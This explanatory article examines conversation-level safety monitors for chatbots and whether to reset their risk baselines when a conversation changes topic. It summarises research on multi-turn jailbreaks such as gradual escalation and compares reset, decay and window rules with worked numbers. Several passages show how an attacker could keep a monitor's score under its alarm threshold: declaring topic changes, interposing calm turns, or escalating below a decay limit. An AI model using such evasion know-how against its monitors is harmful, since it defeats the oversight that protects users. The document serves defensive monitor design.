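# Resetting safety baselines when a conversation changes topic, and how attackers could exploit the reset

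## What is a safety baseline, and why reset it?

Companies that run chatbots often use a safety monitor, which is software separate from the language model that reads the conversation and can raise a warning or block a reply. The simplest monitors score each turn (one user message and the model's reply) on its own and keep no record of it. A conversation-level monitor scores the risk of a conversation from its history, so it needs a reference to compare the current turn with, called a safety baseline. The baseline may be the conversation's opening topic, the level of risk that harmless conversations normally show, or a running total of the small signs of risk so far.

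A safety baseline goes out of date when a conversation changes topic, because the monitor is then comparing the new subject with the old one. An obvious remedy is to reset the baseline, wholly or in part, at that point. Researchers have described many conversation-level monitors, but apparently none that specifies and tests a reset triggered by a change of topic. Anyone assessing the idea therefore has to rely on related results and on how the monitors work.

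### Why a check on each message is not enough

A jailbreak tricks a model into producing what its developer trained it to refuse. Gradual escalation is a jailbreak that approaches a forbidden request through turns that each look acceptable. Its best-known form is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan named and described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). Their conversations began with general, harmless-looking questions and built on the model's own replies. They reported high success rates against the main public chatbots of the time.

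*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the resulting blind spot by three conditions: the conversation as a whole violates a policy, every turn scored alone stays below the turn-level filter's threshold, and some score that takes the history into account crosses its own threshold. The last condition excludes violations that would go undetected even with the history. Lowering the turn-level threshold is a poor fix because these turns resemble ordinary ones, so the filter would start to block ordinary turns too.

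How much history a monitor needs depends on the attack. In *SoK*, a survey of these jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) distinguish observation at the turn level, the session level (the full history of one conversation) and the cross-session level (several linked conversations). They conclude that safety mechanisms confined to single turns are structurally insufficient. In September 2026, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* still described existing defences as working mostly turn by turn.

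Guardrails that judge each turn alone can raise the alarm too late. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured when monitors raised an alarm relative to the model's first harmful reply. On all three test sets, five such guardrails were late on average, by between 0.07 and 0.89 turns. The paper's own monitor, which carries evidence forward from earlier turns, was early by 1.06 to 1.20 turns.

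It also shows up as missed attacks. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that updates an internal summary of the conversation at every turn. The monitor caught 83% of 210 multi-turn attacks, while nine other systems caught between 11% and 61%. The researchers work for the company that makes the monitor, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.

The evidence is mixed on whether an ordinary guard model would do just as well if given the whole transcript, and the results depend heavily on the guard and the attacks. Albrethsen and colleagues tried four language models as guards. Three did worse with the full conversation than with its last five turns, and the fourth did equally well with either. The researchers' explanation is that a long harmless opening dilutes the signal. But Mishra and colleagues found that one small guard model, reading full transcripts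 that included attacks written by people, separated attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation; 0.5 is chance.) Another guard model scored only 0.695 on the same transcripts.

This matters because the models themselves do not reliably refuse. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a May report from the networking company Cisco, compared 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all single prompts, which succeeded 2.74% of the time, but multi-turn attacks against it succeeded 24.68% of the time.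 For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Crescendo-style attacks succeeded 20.04% of the time across the 15 models, the lowest rate among the five strategies compared.

These models date from spring 2026, and the rates may not hold for their successors. All three Amazon Nova models were exceptions, resisting multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that a finished product adds, and they chose hard prompts, so the percentages do not estimate how often real users succeed. Chang is quoted in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* as saying that such filters reduce the risk without removing it. Still, Cisco had earlier found the same weakness in eight open-weight models, where multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. Cisco's numbers support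 the need for some defence against escalation, but they do not show whether conversation-level monitors work, and Cisco sells protective software of this general kind.

### The anchor, and how to measure distance from it

An anchor is a stored representation of a conversation's starting topic or purpose. To build one, a monitor uses a text embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector), typically several hundred long, that a trained model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each vector defines a direction in a space of many dimensions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions agree. Identical vectors score 1, and random vectors in such a space usually score near 0 (*SAHOO*, 2026). Because the method compares content rather than vocabulary, two sentences with hardly a word in common can still score as similar. *Convergence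 of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) chose cosine similarity for this reason.

Drift is the distance in meaning between the anchor and the present state of the conversation. Mishra and colleagues embed the user's declared purpose at the start, call the result $e_0$, embed a summary of the conversation at each turn $t$, call that $e_t$, and compute

$$\text{drift}(t) = 1 - \frac{e_0 \cdot e_t}{\|e_0\|\,\|e_t\|}.$$

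The fraction is the cosine similarity. Drift is 0 when the conversation is exactly where it began, about 1 when the two texts are unrelated, and at most 2.

Suppose a user discusses pruning roses for a while, then asks which expenses a self-employed person can deduct from tax. If the similarity to the anchor falls to 0.1, drift is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. This is above the default warning level of 0.85 in Mishra and colleagues' system, so the monitor issues a warning even though the user has neither said nor intended anything harmful.

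The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance* (2026), a study of how dialogue systems might discount irrelevant turns, used the first two turns of each dialogue as the anchor. Unrelated turns inserted by the experimenters had an average drift of 0.879 (standard deviation 0.103). Turns that belonged to the dialogue also had a surprisingly high average drift of 0.698 (standard deviation 0.165). If both sets of values followed a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 would catch about 61% of the unrelated turns and about 18% of the genuine ones. The study compared single turns with the anchor, whereas Mishra and colleagues compare a summary, so the figures carry over only roughly. But they do suggest that drift in ordinary conversation is quite close to the warning level even when nobody changes the subject.

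A threshold also means little without the formula used to calculate the distance. *SAHOO* divides the same distance by two to keep it between 0 and 1, so the move from roses to taxes would score 0.45.

Mishra and colleagues call drift a weak indicator, and crossing 0.85 produces a warning, not a block. They combine drift with two other signals: the model's disclosure of sensitive information and a decline in its refusals. With their default weights, a drift of 0.9 adds about 0.16 to a combined score that triggers a warning at 0.45. On their benchmark, where every attack had a harmless counterpart on the same topic, drift alone reached an AUROC of 0.553, barely better than chance. Drift measures distance from the starting topic, not danger, so a monitor that relies on it will flag some harmless conversations and miss some harmful ones.

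### Normal risk and accumulated risk

The two other kinds of baseline leave the topic aside and deal with risk directly. Yan and colleagues use both. Their monitor first gives each turn a risk estimate between 0 and 1 and converts it to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the turn is risky divided by the probability that it is not. Call this $\Lambda_t$. The normal risk level, $\kappa$, is the average of the same quantity over harmless conversations. The accumulated score $G_t$ then follows a rule known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to detect changes in a stream of measurements:

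$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa), \qquad G_0 = 0.$$

A turn above the normal level adds its excess to the score $G_t$, and a turn below that level lowers the score. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long harmless opening cannot offset later turns above the normal level. The monitor raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a threshold.

Suppose the normal risk estimate is 5% (−2.94 in log-odds), and five turns in a row are each estimated at 12% (−1.99). No sensible turn-level filter would stop a message at 12% risk. But each of these turns adds the difference, 0.95, to the score, so the fifth turn brings it to 4.76 and sets off an alarm with a threshold of 4.5.

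Adding the turn scores is essential because a weighted average can miss persistence. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that if every turn scores the same, the weighted average equals that score however long the conversation lasts, so twenty equally suspicious turns score the same as one. In Corll's example, four turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5 and pass under a threshold of 0.7, while a formula that raises the score for persistence gives the same conversation 0.95.

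But an accumulated score helps against gradual escalation only if the turn-level estimate rises at least slightly above normal. Corll's system scores turns by searching for suspicious phrases, and it detected none of the attacks in a Crescendo-style collection because the individual messages contained no such phrases and each scored zero. This is why Yan and colleagues base their turn-level estimate on a language model's internal activity instead of the wording.

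The accumulated score is a baseline in the sense of a starting point, whereas the anchor and the normal level are standards of comparison. The same mild question may pass unnoticed when the score is 0 but trigger an alarm when it is 4.

### Three things called a reset

Engineers use the word for at least three operations, and only the first is the subject here.

Resetting the monitor's baseline changes what it compares later turns against. If the baseline is an anchor, the monitor replaces the stored topic with the new one. If it is an accumulated score, the monitor sets the score to zero or keeps only part of it. If it is a normal risk level, that level could change too, since ordinary questions about medicines presumably look riskier than ordinary questions about roses.

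Clearing the conversation history acts on the model instead. A language model writes each reply from the text it receives, which normally includes the earlier turns, so deleting those turns removes their direct influence on the next reply. The third operation, repeating the model's instructions to it, adds a reminder of the rules to that text and deletes nothing. Mishra and colleagues list policy reminders, memory pruning and ending a session after repeated violations among the measures that production systems already use, and they intend their monitor to run alongside these measures.

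Confusing a monitor reset with clearing the conversation history is a serious mistake. If an operator resets only the monitor, the earlier turns no longer count toward the risk score but stay in the model's input. Anything an attacker prepared in those turns can still affect the next reply. The monitor then has less information about the conversation than the model does.

### The dilemma

People normally change the subject during a conversation. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) cites a count of about eight topics per conversation in a well-known collection of recorded telephone calls, which last about six minutes on average. It also cites another description of the same collection that gives only one or two topics per call, so the count depends on how narrowly a topic is defined. The paper cautions that talk between people and language models is intrinsically different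 from talk between people. Even so, it would be odd for a monitor to be designed on the assumption that every user stays on one subject.

Without a reset, a monitor may flag people who have only changed the subject, though how often this happens would need to be measured. An anchor causes the problem directly, as with the gardener and the taxes. An accumulated score causes it less visibly. A few questions about pesticides may raise the score a little, and a later question about headache tablets then starts from that higher level.

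A reset may erase the evidence the monitor is meant to collect. In the example of five turns at 12%, the score is 2.86 after three turns. If the monitor then marks a new topic and resets the score to zero, the remaining two turns raise it only to 1.90 and no alarm follows, even though the turns and their risk are the same. The decision that the topic has changed is least reliable in the cases that matter most, because one of the threats in the taxonomy of Mishra and colleagues is a conversation whose purpose moves from harmless to harmful through small shifts of topic.

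In Li and colleagues' terms, a full reset also narrows what the monitor observes. It scores only a segment, the run of turns between two declared topic changes, instead of the whole session. Li and colleagues describe attackers who spread a harmful goal over separate conversations, so that a defender has to link the conversations to see it. A monitor that starts from zero at each new topic gives attackers the same gap within a single conversation.

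## How often do harmless topic changes cause false alarms?

A direct test would compare two groups of harmless conversations that are alike except that users in one group change the subject. It would measure each group's false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that a monitor flags. Apparently nobody has published such a test. The closest evidence comes from tests of monitors on ordinary chats, some of which presumably change topic. Most of that evidence is unfavorable to monitors that rely on distance alone.

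### Harmless chats that outscored attacks

Mishra and colleagues ran the most directly relevant test. They scored 750 gradual escalation attacks from CoSafe, a public collection of conversations for safety testing, and 132 harmless chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Every conversation had three turns. The score was their simple weighted sum of drift, disclosure of sensitive information and declining refusals.

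The score usually ranked harmless chats above attacks. Its AUROC was 0.083, so a randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen harmless chat only about one time in twelve. The threshold that caught 90% of the attacks also flagged 97.7% of the harmless chats. Flagging conversations at random would have done slightly better, catching 90% of the attacks while flagging 90% of the harmless chats.

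The researchers conclude that drift responds to how much the topic varies, rather than to harm. An attacker who builds each question on the last reply stays fairly close to the starting subject, while an ordinary user, like the gardener who went on to ask about taxes, may move much further from it.

The result was even worse in an earlier trial, where all 120 harmless chats crossed a threshold that the researchers had set using only CoSafe. That threshold was just 0.018, because CoSafe's comparison conversations had a single turn each and so could not drift. At a threshold of 0.643, taken from the researchers' own benchmark, the same score flagged none of 1,000 harmless chats. The higher threshold avoids false alarms largely by flagging fewer chats of any kind, including attacks. The CoSafe attacks average only 0.152 on this score, so at least three-quarters of them must fall below 0.643.

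### Is drift really to blame?

Other results in the same paper make the diagnosis look doubtful, or at least incomplete. In a second test, Mishra and colleagues compared the same 750 attacks with 222 harmless three-turn chats from ShareGPT. The combined score did just as badly, with an AUROC of 0.063, but drift alone reached 0.616, which is weak but above chance. If drift had caused the harmless chats to score higher than the attacks, drift alone should also have ranked them higher.

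The disclosure signal is a more likely cause of the false alarms. It relies on software that picks out the names of people, organisations and places in the model's replies, and the researchers say elsewhere that it reaches its maximum in long harmless chats and accounts for most of the combined score. By default, it can add up to 0.45 to that score, while a jump to a completely unrelated topic adds only 0.175.

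Covering several topics could still contribute to false alarms in this way, since such a chat presumably names more people and places. But replacing the anchor would then help little, because the names would still count. The second test doesn't rule out drift as a cause of false alarms either. Used alone, at the threshold that caught 90% of the attacks, it flagged 64% of the harmless chats.

Some false alarms have nothing to do with a change of topic. On the researchers' benchmark, which matches attacks with harmless conversations on the same topics, drift alone flagged 67% of the harmless conversations, again at a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks. Drift's AUROC on that benchmark was near chance overall but varied widely by attack type. It was 0.992 for attacks that split a forbidden request into fragments, 1.000 for attacks that wear down the model's refusals, and 0.000 for attacks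 that collect facts about a person, meaning that every harmless conversation scored higher than every attack.

A later version of the benchmark comes closer to testing topic changes deliberately. It adds attacks that bury a harmful request among long, unrelated harmless turns, and pairs them with harmless conversations that cover the same mixture of topics. Drift alone scored 0.792 on these and the combined score 0.255, so the reversal again appears only when the other signals are added. Two guard models that read the full transcripts scored 1.000. Software generated these conversations from templates, so the perfect scores are weak evidence about real chats, but they do suggest that a monitor that reads the content can avoid mistaking harmless topic changes for an attack.

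Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same three signals plus a few simple measures such as reply length. In the test with 132 harmless chats, it reached an AUROC of 0.992 but flagged 45% of them at the threshold for catching 90% of attacks. These figures seem inconsistent. An AUROC of 0.992 means that harmless chats outscore attacks in only about 0.8% of pairs, and every flagged harmless chat outscores the 10% of attacks that the threshold misses, so the false-positive rate should be about 8% at most. The network's scores may have bunched so tightly that no usable threshold could separate them, a problem the researchers describe in a related version of the network. On the larger set of 222 harmless chats, a version trained only on synthetic conversations flagged 16%, with an AUROC of 0.919.

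The harmless sample has only 132 chats, so even if the 45% is right for them, the rate for similar chats could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 54%. A more serious limitation is that all the chats come from one source, last three turns, and contain none of the keywords the researchers treated as unsafe. The researchers also did not sort the chats by whether the user changed the subject, so their diagnosis is still an inference.

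### Distance travelled inside the model

A monitor can also measure movement in the model's own internal state. As a language model reads a conversation, its layers turn the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, records one such list, $v_t$, at each user message, after the model has read everything up to that point. The path length adds up the distances between successive lists:

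$$C_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} \|v_i - v_{i-1}\|.$$

Kulkarni proposes that an attacker has to take the model through several phases (winning trust, changing direction, escalating) and that each phase moves the activations somewhere new. The activations therefore travel farther in total than in a harmless conversation, whichever direction the attack takes. Kulkarni calls this pattern "adversarial restlessness".

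A change of subject should also move the activations, and path length never shrinks. In an invented example, five ordinary steps of 10 units each bring the total to 50, and a jump to an unrelated subject adds 40. The total is now 90 and cannot fall below that for the rest of the conversation.

Path length alone produces many false alarms. A simple threshold on it caught 99–100% of attacks but flagged between 29% and 62% of harmless conversations. Kulkarni's full detector raises far fewer. It feeds the activations, the path length and four related measures of movement to a trained classifier. On synthetic conversations, it caught 93.8% of attacks and flagged 3.5% of harmless conversations (seven out of 200). Without the five measures of movement, it caught only 76.2% of attacks.

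The best of four versions, each built for a different language model, caught 89.4% of attacks in a mixed set of synthetic and real conversations, with a false-positive rate of 2.4%. For the same language model, the breakdown by source shows false-positive rates of 2.0% on synthetic chats and 5.4% on real ones, with only 55.3% of attacks caught in the real chats. Weighted by the number of harmless chats of each kind, those rates average 4.6%, not 2.4%, so the lower figure is best treated with caution.

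Whether the harmless conversations changed subject depends on their source. The synthetic ones fall into four categories (technical, creative, academic and professional security discussions), none of which is about changing topic. Each published example stays on one subject, such as protecting a power grid's control systems. The real ones come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with various chatbots, and Kulkarni kept only those with at least seven user messages. Some of these users must have changed the subject, but the labels record only whether a message was harmful.

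"Topic change" is one of seven attack strategies named in a third source of data, which consists entirely of attacks. A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat a new topic as a warning sign in itself, though the harmless real chats may counteract this. As a control, Kulkarni proposes subtracting the movement of a harmless conversation on the same topics from the movement of the attack, but leaves this to future work.

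### Tidy test chats and untidy real ones

Monitors often raise far fewer false alarms on harmless conversations written for a test than on real ones. When Kulkarni trained the detector only on synthetic conversations, it flagged 99.1% of the harmless chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Adding real conversations to the training data lowered the false alarm rate on the mixed set to 2–4%.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found the same gap with a very different detector. Their detector computes the direction in which training would adjust a model's parameters to make it comply with a request, and compares this with the direction typical of unsafe requests. They set a threshold using 183 polished, on-topic synthetic chats about subjects such as cooking and travel. The threshold flagged 8.7% of those chats, but 90.9% of 2,000 real ChatGPT conversations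 from the WildChat dataset (*WildChat*, 2024).

Topic changes may not explain this difference, because the two sets differ in many other ways. The real chats were longer, and the detector keeps the highest score in a conversation, so a longer chat has more chances to cross the threshold. The real chats also included role-play, heated language and material close to what safety policies restrict. Some contained jailbreak templates, so not every alarm was false. Still, a false-positive rate measured on tidy, single-topic chats is a poor guide to the rate in real use.

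Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging figures in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. They trained a detector on about 98,600 whole conversations, roughly half of them harmless. Their 8,182 harmless test conversations included synthetic ones designed to resemble attacks, in part by changing topic. The detector caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same task, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%.

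The 2.8% is an average over all the harmless conversations, so the rate among those that change topic could be much higher. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company. Still, the result suggests that a detector with enough varied training data can handle much of the messiness of ordinary conversation without an explicit reset.

### What a low rate means when attacks are rare

Even with a false-positive rate of 1.2%, most of a monitor's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the other 9,999 produce about 120 false alarms (9,999 × 0.012). Even if the monitor catches every attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms are genuine.

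In general, if $b$ is the share of conversations that are attacks, the number of false alarms for each attack caught is

$$\frac{\text{false-positive rate} \times (1-b)}{\text{share of attacks caught} \times b}.$$

A larger share of a detector's alarms are correct on test sets than in real use, because test sets contain far more attacks. Attacks make up 41.7% of the test set that Hu and colleagues used, and 95.9% of their detector's alarms were correct. If attacks made up one in 10,000 cases, only about 0.3% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

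The table applies the formula to several published results, assuming one attack in 10,000 conversations. The rates come from different test sets, so the rows are not a fair ranking of the monitors.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical monitor | 1.2% | 100% | 120 |
| Full activation detector, best version (Kulkarni) | 2.4% | 89.4% | about 270 |
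| Whole-conversation detector (Hu and colleagues) | 2.8% | 92.1% | about 300 |
| Path length alone (Kulkarni) | 29–62% | 99–100% | about 2,900–6,300 |
| Drift alone, 222 harmless chats (Mishra and colleagues) | 64% | 90% | about 7,200 |

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true share will vary between products. One rough check comes from Mishra and colleagues, who used moderation labels to search 200,000 English WildChat conversations for escalating attacks and found 59, or about one in 3,400. At that rate, the hypothetical monitor would raise about 41 false alarms per attack. The labels may well have missed subtle attacks, which are the ones a conversation-level monitor is meant to catch.

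With 120 false alarms for every attack, a monitor that blocks the conversation or calls for human review each time would probably be unusable. If it only asks the user to clarify their question, the false alarms are a nuisance.

### How often do people change the subject?

The available data give only loose limits on the false-alarm rate. *WildChat* concludes from looking through examples that users often change topic within a conversation, but it gives no rate. One of its examples goes from a question about whether it is wrong to feel depressed to a request for computer code.

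*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) comes closer to counting topic changes. It classifies the user messages in multi-turn WildChat conversations and finds that 27.1% are opening requests and 40.4% are later new requests. Each conversation has one opening request, so there are about 1.5 later new requests per conversation. Many of these do not change the topic, such as a real question after "hi" or a second translation request after a first. The average number of topic changes must therefore be below 1.5, possibly far below.

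Most recorded chats are also too short to change topic. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), two-turn conversations make up over 60% of WildChat and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The paper appears to count each message as a turn. If so, each of these conversations is a single question and answer, and fewer than 40% of WildChat conversations could change topic. However, both collections are a few years old, and *ThoughtTrace* describes a move towards longer conversations. The median in its own collection is eight messages.

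Knowing exactly how often harmless conversations change topic is not enough to work out how many false alarms a reset could prevent. Suppose that a fifth of harmless conversations change topic, and that a monitor flags 4% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.2%, and two-thirds of the false alarms come from conversations that change topic. A reset that lowered their rate to 0.5% would cut the overall rate to 0.5% too. With one attack per 10,000 harmless conversations, that is a drop from 120 false alarms per attack to 50. But if the monitor flags 1.2% of both groups, the overall rate is the same and a reset has no excess to remove. To tell these cases apart, an operator would have to mark the topic changes in a sample of harmless conversations and calculate the two rates separately.

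## Which reset rules are possible, and what does each do to the risk score?

When the topic changes, a monitor could discard its whole record of risk, keep part of it, or replace only the topic it compares against. No published monitor appears to do any of these. The closest design, *Temporal Context Awareness* (Kulkarni and Namer, 2025), instead counts a change of subject as a sign of risk.

Their monitor uses a language model to rate the risk of each turn, $I_t$, on a scale where 5 means critical. It also computes a pattern score, $P_t$, which rises when the conversation switches language, moves to a new subject area, shows signs of time pressure or touches prohibited content. The risk score combines both with the score from the turn before:

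$$R_t = \alpha R_{t-1} + \beta I_t + \gamma P_t.$$

In the paper's worked case, a user writes a story about robots nicknamed "immigrants", then steers it towards trafficking and evading the police. The first turn, with a rating of 4 and a pattern score of 0.6, brings the risk score to 2.12, above the warning level of 1.65. The second, with a rating of 5 and the same pattern score, brings it to 3.256, above the blocking level of 2.475. Weights of 0.3 on the previous risk score, 0.5 on the rating and 0.2 on the pattern score reproduce both results exactly (for the second turn, 0.3 × 2.12 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.256).

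If those are the weights, changing the subject adds very little to the score. The 0.6 comes from the change of subject and the prohibited content together, and it adds only 0.12. The first weight matters much more because it discards 70% of the earlier score at every turn, whatever the topic. Kulkarni and Namer give no false-positive rate, so their paper doesn't show whether penalizing topic changes harms ordinary users.

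### One formula for most of the rules

Most of the possible rules differ only in how much of the old risk score they keep, and when. Let $S_{t-1}$ be the score carried into a turn, $x_t$ the evidence from that turn (positive if it looks riskier than normal, negative if it looks safer), and $\lambda_t$ the fraction of the old score that the monitor keeps. Then

$$S_t = \max(0,\; \lambda_t S_{t-1} + x_t).$$

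Some of the rules below need a topic-shift detector, which is software that decides whether a turn begins a new topic.

| Rule | Fraction of the old score kept | What triggers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reset | All of it, at every turn | Nothing |
| Full reset | None at a declared topic change, otherwise all | Topic-shift detector |
| Partial carry-over | A fixed fraction, such as half, at a declared topic change, otherwise all | Topic-shift detector |
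| Graded carry-over | Less, the further the conversation moves | Measured distance |
| Decay | A fixed fraction below 1, at every turn | Each new turn |

Two other rules need their own formulas. A sliding window adds up only the evidence from the last $w$ turns. A new anchor leaves the risk score unchanged and replaces the stored topic from which the monitor measures drift.

The first three rules differ in how much new evidence it takes to raise an alarm after a topic change. Suppose the score is 3 and the alarm threshold is 4. Without a reset, the new topic has to add only 1. With half carry-over it has to add 2.5, and with a full reset it has to add 4.

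Graded carry-over avoids a yes-or-no decision about the topic. A possible formula comes from *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance*, the study of how dialogue systems might discount irrelevant turns. It multiplies a turn's contribution to the running context by

$$w = \exp(-k \cdot \max(0,\; \Delta_t - \theta_t)),$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the turn's drift, $\theta_t$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how steeply the weight falls. A safety monitor could use the same expression for $\lambda_t$. With $k = 5$ and a threshold of 0.7 (both invented here), a turn at 0.879, the study's average for unrelated turns, gives a weight of 0.41. A risk score of 3 would fall to about 1.2.

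Copying the study's method unchanged would be dangerous, though. The method gives less weight to the off-topic turn, which makes sense in the study because the experimenters inserted that turn as noise. In a safety monitor, the same weighting would discount the risk of the new request and leave the old score intact, so a harmful question on a new subject would count for less than half its full weight.

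### What a cumulative sum already discards

The cumulative-sum monitor of Yan and colleagues never responds to a topic change. In the notation above, it keeps all of the old score ($\lambda_t = 1$), and $x_t$ is the turn's log-odds of risk minus the normal level. Its floor at zero acts as a mild reset, because it discards the negative score that calm turns would otherwise build up.

The floor has an exact interpretation. The score at any turn equals the largest total obtainable by starting the sum at any earlier point in the conversation, or 0 if every such total is negative:

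$$G_t = \max_{0 \le k \le t} \; \sum_{i=k+1}^{t} (\Lambda_i - \kappa).$$

So the rule already effectively uses the segment with the strongest evidence of an attack. A full reset excludes segments that start before the latest topic change, which can lower the score but never raise it. With this kind of monitor, a reset can therefore cause missed attacks but no new false alarms.

Calm turns also lower the score, even when the topic doesn't change. At −0.5 per turn, a score of 3 falls to zero after six calm turns. A user who moves from pesticides to tax returns might therefore erase the score by asking enough harmless questions.

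Yan and colleagues cite a proof that the cumulative sum detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that successive measurements are independent and that their distribution under normal conditions is known and constant. Conversations probably violate both assumptions. If a monitor keeps using the normal level for roses after the user switches to medicines, it will add the difference between the two topics' normal levels to the score at every turn.

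A monitor could correct for this by replacing the normal level $\kappa$ when the topic changes, without changing the accumulated score. It would need an estimate of normal risk for each kind of topic. This is also the only change that could raise a cumulative sum, because the same turn adds more to the sum when the new topic has a lower normal level.

The monitor did well in tests that excluded topic changes. On XGuard-Train, the largest of its three test sets, it caught 88.7% of attacks and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations, with an AUROC of 0.908. On the other two sets, its false-positive rates were 6.6% and 8.0%, and its AUROC was 0.912 and 0.915. TARS, a method that retrains the chatbot's own model, had lower false-positive rates on all three sets (4.2–5.9%) but gave less warning. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the monitor would raise about 890 false alarms for each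 attack it caught at its XGuard-Train rates.

For each attack, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the topic of the attack's first message, so that the monitor couldn't succeed by recognizing dangerous topics. The harmless conversations were therefore meant to stay on one subject, and their false-positive rates are weak evidence of how often the monitor would flag harmless users who move between subjects.

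Removing the cumulative sum raised the false-positive rate on XGuard-Train from 7.9% to 13.8%. It also raised the share of attacks caught from 88.7% to 93.8%, and alarms came 0.38 turns earlier on average. Using the sum therefore made the monitor flag fewer attacks as well as fewer harmless chats, so it's hard to know how much it improved the monitor's ability to distinguish them.

The full system can also raise an alarm when the score is fairly high but still below the threshold. A small network predicts how the model's internal state would develop over the next three turns if the user were attacking and if the user were harmless. The system simulates eight futures of each kind and raises an alarm if the attack futures end with much higher scores. Without this component, the system caught only 75.4% of attacks and flagged 10.2% of harmless conversations. It's odd that removing the component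 increased false alarms, because the component can only add alarms. Presumably the researchers retrained the monitor or changed its threshold for that comparison.

### Two conversations under different rules

An invented example shows how the rules trade false alarms against missed attacks. It uses the cumulative sum without the simulated futures and raises an alarm when the score reaches 4.

In the harmless conversation, a gardener asks two questions about how poisonous some pesticides are, and each adds 1.5 to the risk score. The gardener then changes the subject to headache tablets. The first question is routine and subtracts 0.5, while the second, about the maximum dose, adds 1.5. If the normal risk estimate is 5%, a turn that adds 1.5 has an estimate of about 19%.

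The attack also has a declared topic change after the second turn, but each of its four turns adds 1.5. The table gives the score after each turn, up to the first alarm.

| Rule | Harmless conversation | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No reset | 1.5, 3, 2.5, 4 (false alarm) | 1.5, 3, 4.5 (alarm at turn 3) |
| Half carry-over | 1.5, 3, 1, 2.5 | 1.5, 3, 3, 4.5 (alarm at turn 4) |
| Full reset | 1.5, 3, 0, 1.5 | 1.5, 3, 1.5, 3 (no alarm) |
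| Decay, keeping 80% each turn | 1.5, 2.7, 1.7, 2.8 | 1.5, 2.7, 3.7, 4.4 (alarm at turn 4) |
| Sliding window of three turns | 1.5, 3, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 3, 4.5 (alarm at turn 3) |

Half carry-over classifies both conversations correctly, with a delay of one turn. But decay does equally well here without a topic-shift detector, and the sliding window does better. Raising the alarm threshold from 4 to 5 would also work without a reset, because the harmless conversation's score would stop at 4 and the attack's would reach 6 at turn 4. A reset rule that outperforms an unchanged monitor may therefore be no better than a higher threshold.

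Partial carry-over has a clearer advantage over a higher threshold in long conversations with many topics. Suppose each topic in a harmless conversation adds a net 1.5 to the risk score. Without a reset, the score is 6 after four topics and will eventually pass any threshold. With half carry-over, the score after each topic is 1.5, 2.25, 2.63 and 2.81, and it never exceeds 3. In general, if each topic adds $e$, the score approaches $e/(1-\lambda)$. The same limit can keep an attacker's score below the threshold if the attacker can get topic changes declared often enough.

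No reset rule can distinguish between two conversations with the same scores and the same declared topic changes. If the gardener's last two questions had each added 1.5, every rule in the table would have treated the gardener and the attacker the same way. Telling them apart would require better evidence about the individual turns or how they relate to each other.

### Decay and sliding windows

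With decay, the monitor doesn't have to decide whether the topic has changed, but it can't detect slow escalation below a certain strength. If every turn adds the same amount $x$ and the monitor keeps a fraction $d$ of the old score, the score approaches $x/(1-d)$. For example, a monitor that keeps 80% of the old score and has a threshold of 4 never raises an alarm for turns that add 0.7 each, because the limit is 3.5. Without decay, the sixth such turn would set off the alarm.

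Faster decay brings the monitor closer to scoring each turn alone. With the weights inferred above for Kulkarni and Namer, a conversation in which every turn is rated 2 and has no suspicious patterns never scores above 1.43, so it doesn't trigger a warning. If every turn is rated 3 instead, the score passes the warning level at the second turn but levels off at 2.14, below the blocking level. Repeating the same rating raises the score by at most 43% over that of a single turn.

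Mishra and colleagues suggest a more selective form of decay for very long sessions, in which the sensitivity of old entries in their monitor's record of disclosures would fade with time. They also suggest keeping only the riskiest entries and any that came up recently. A sufficiently sensitive disclosure would then stay on record regardless of its age, which seems safer than discarding everything old. They recommend both measures for controlling memory use and do not test them as ways to handle topic changes.

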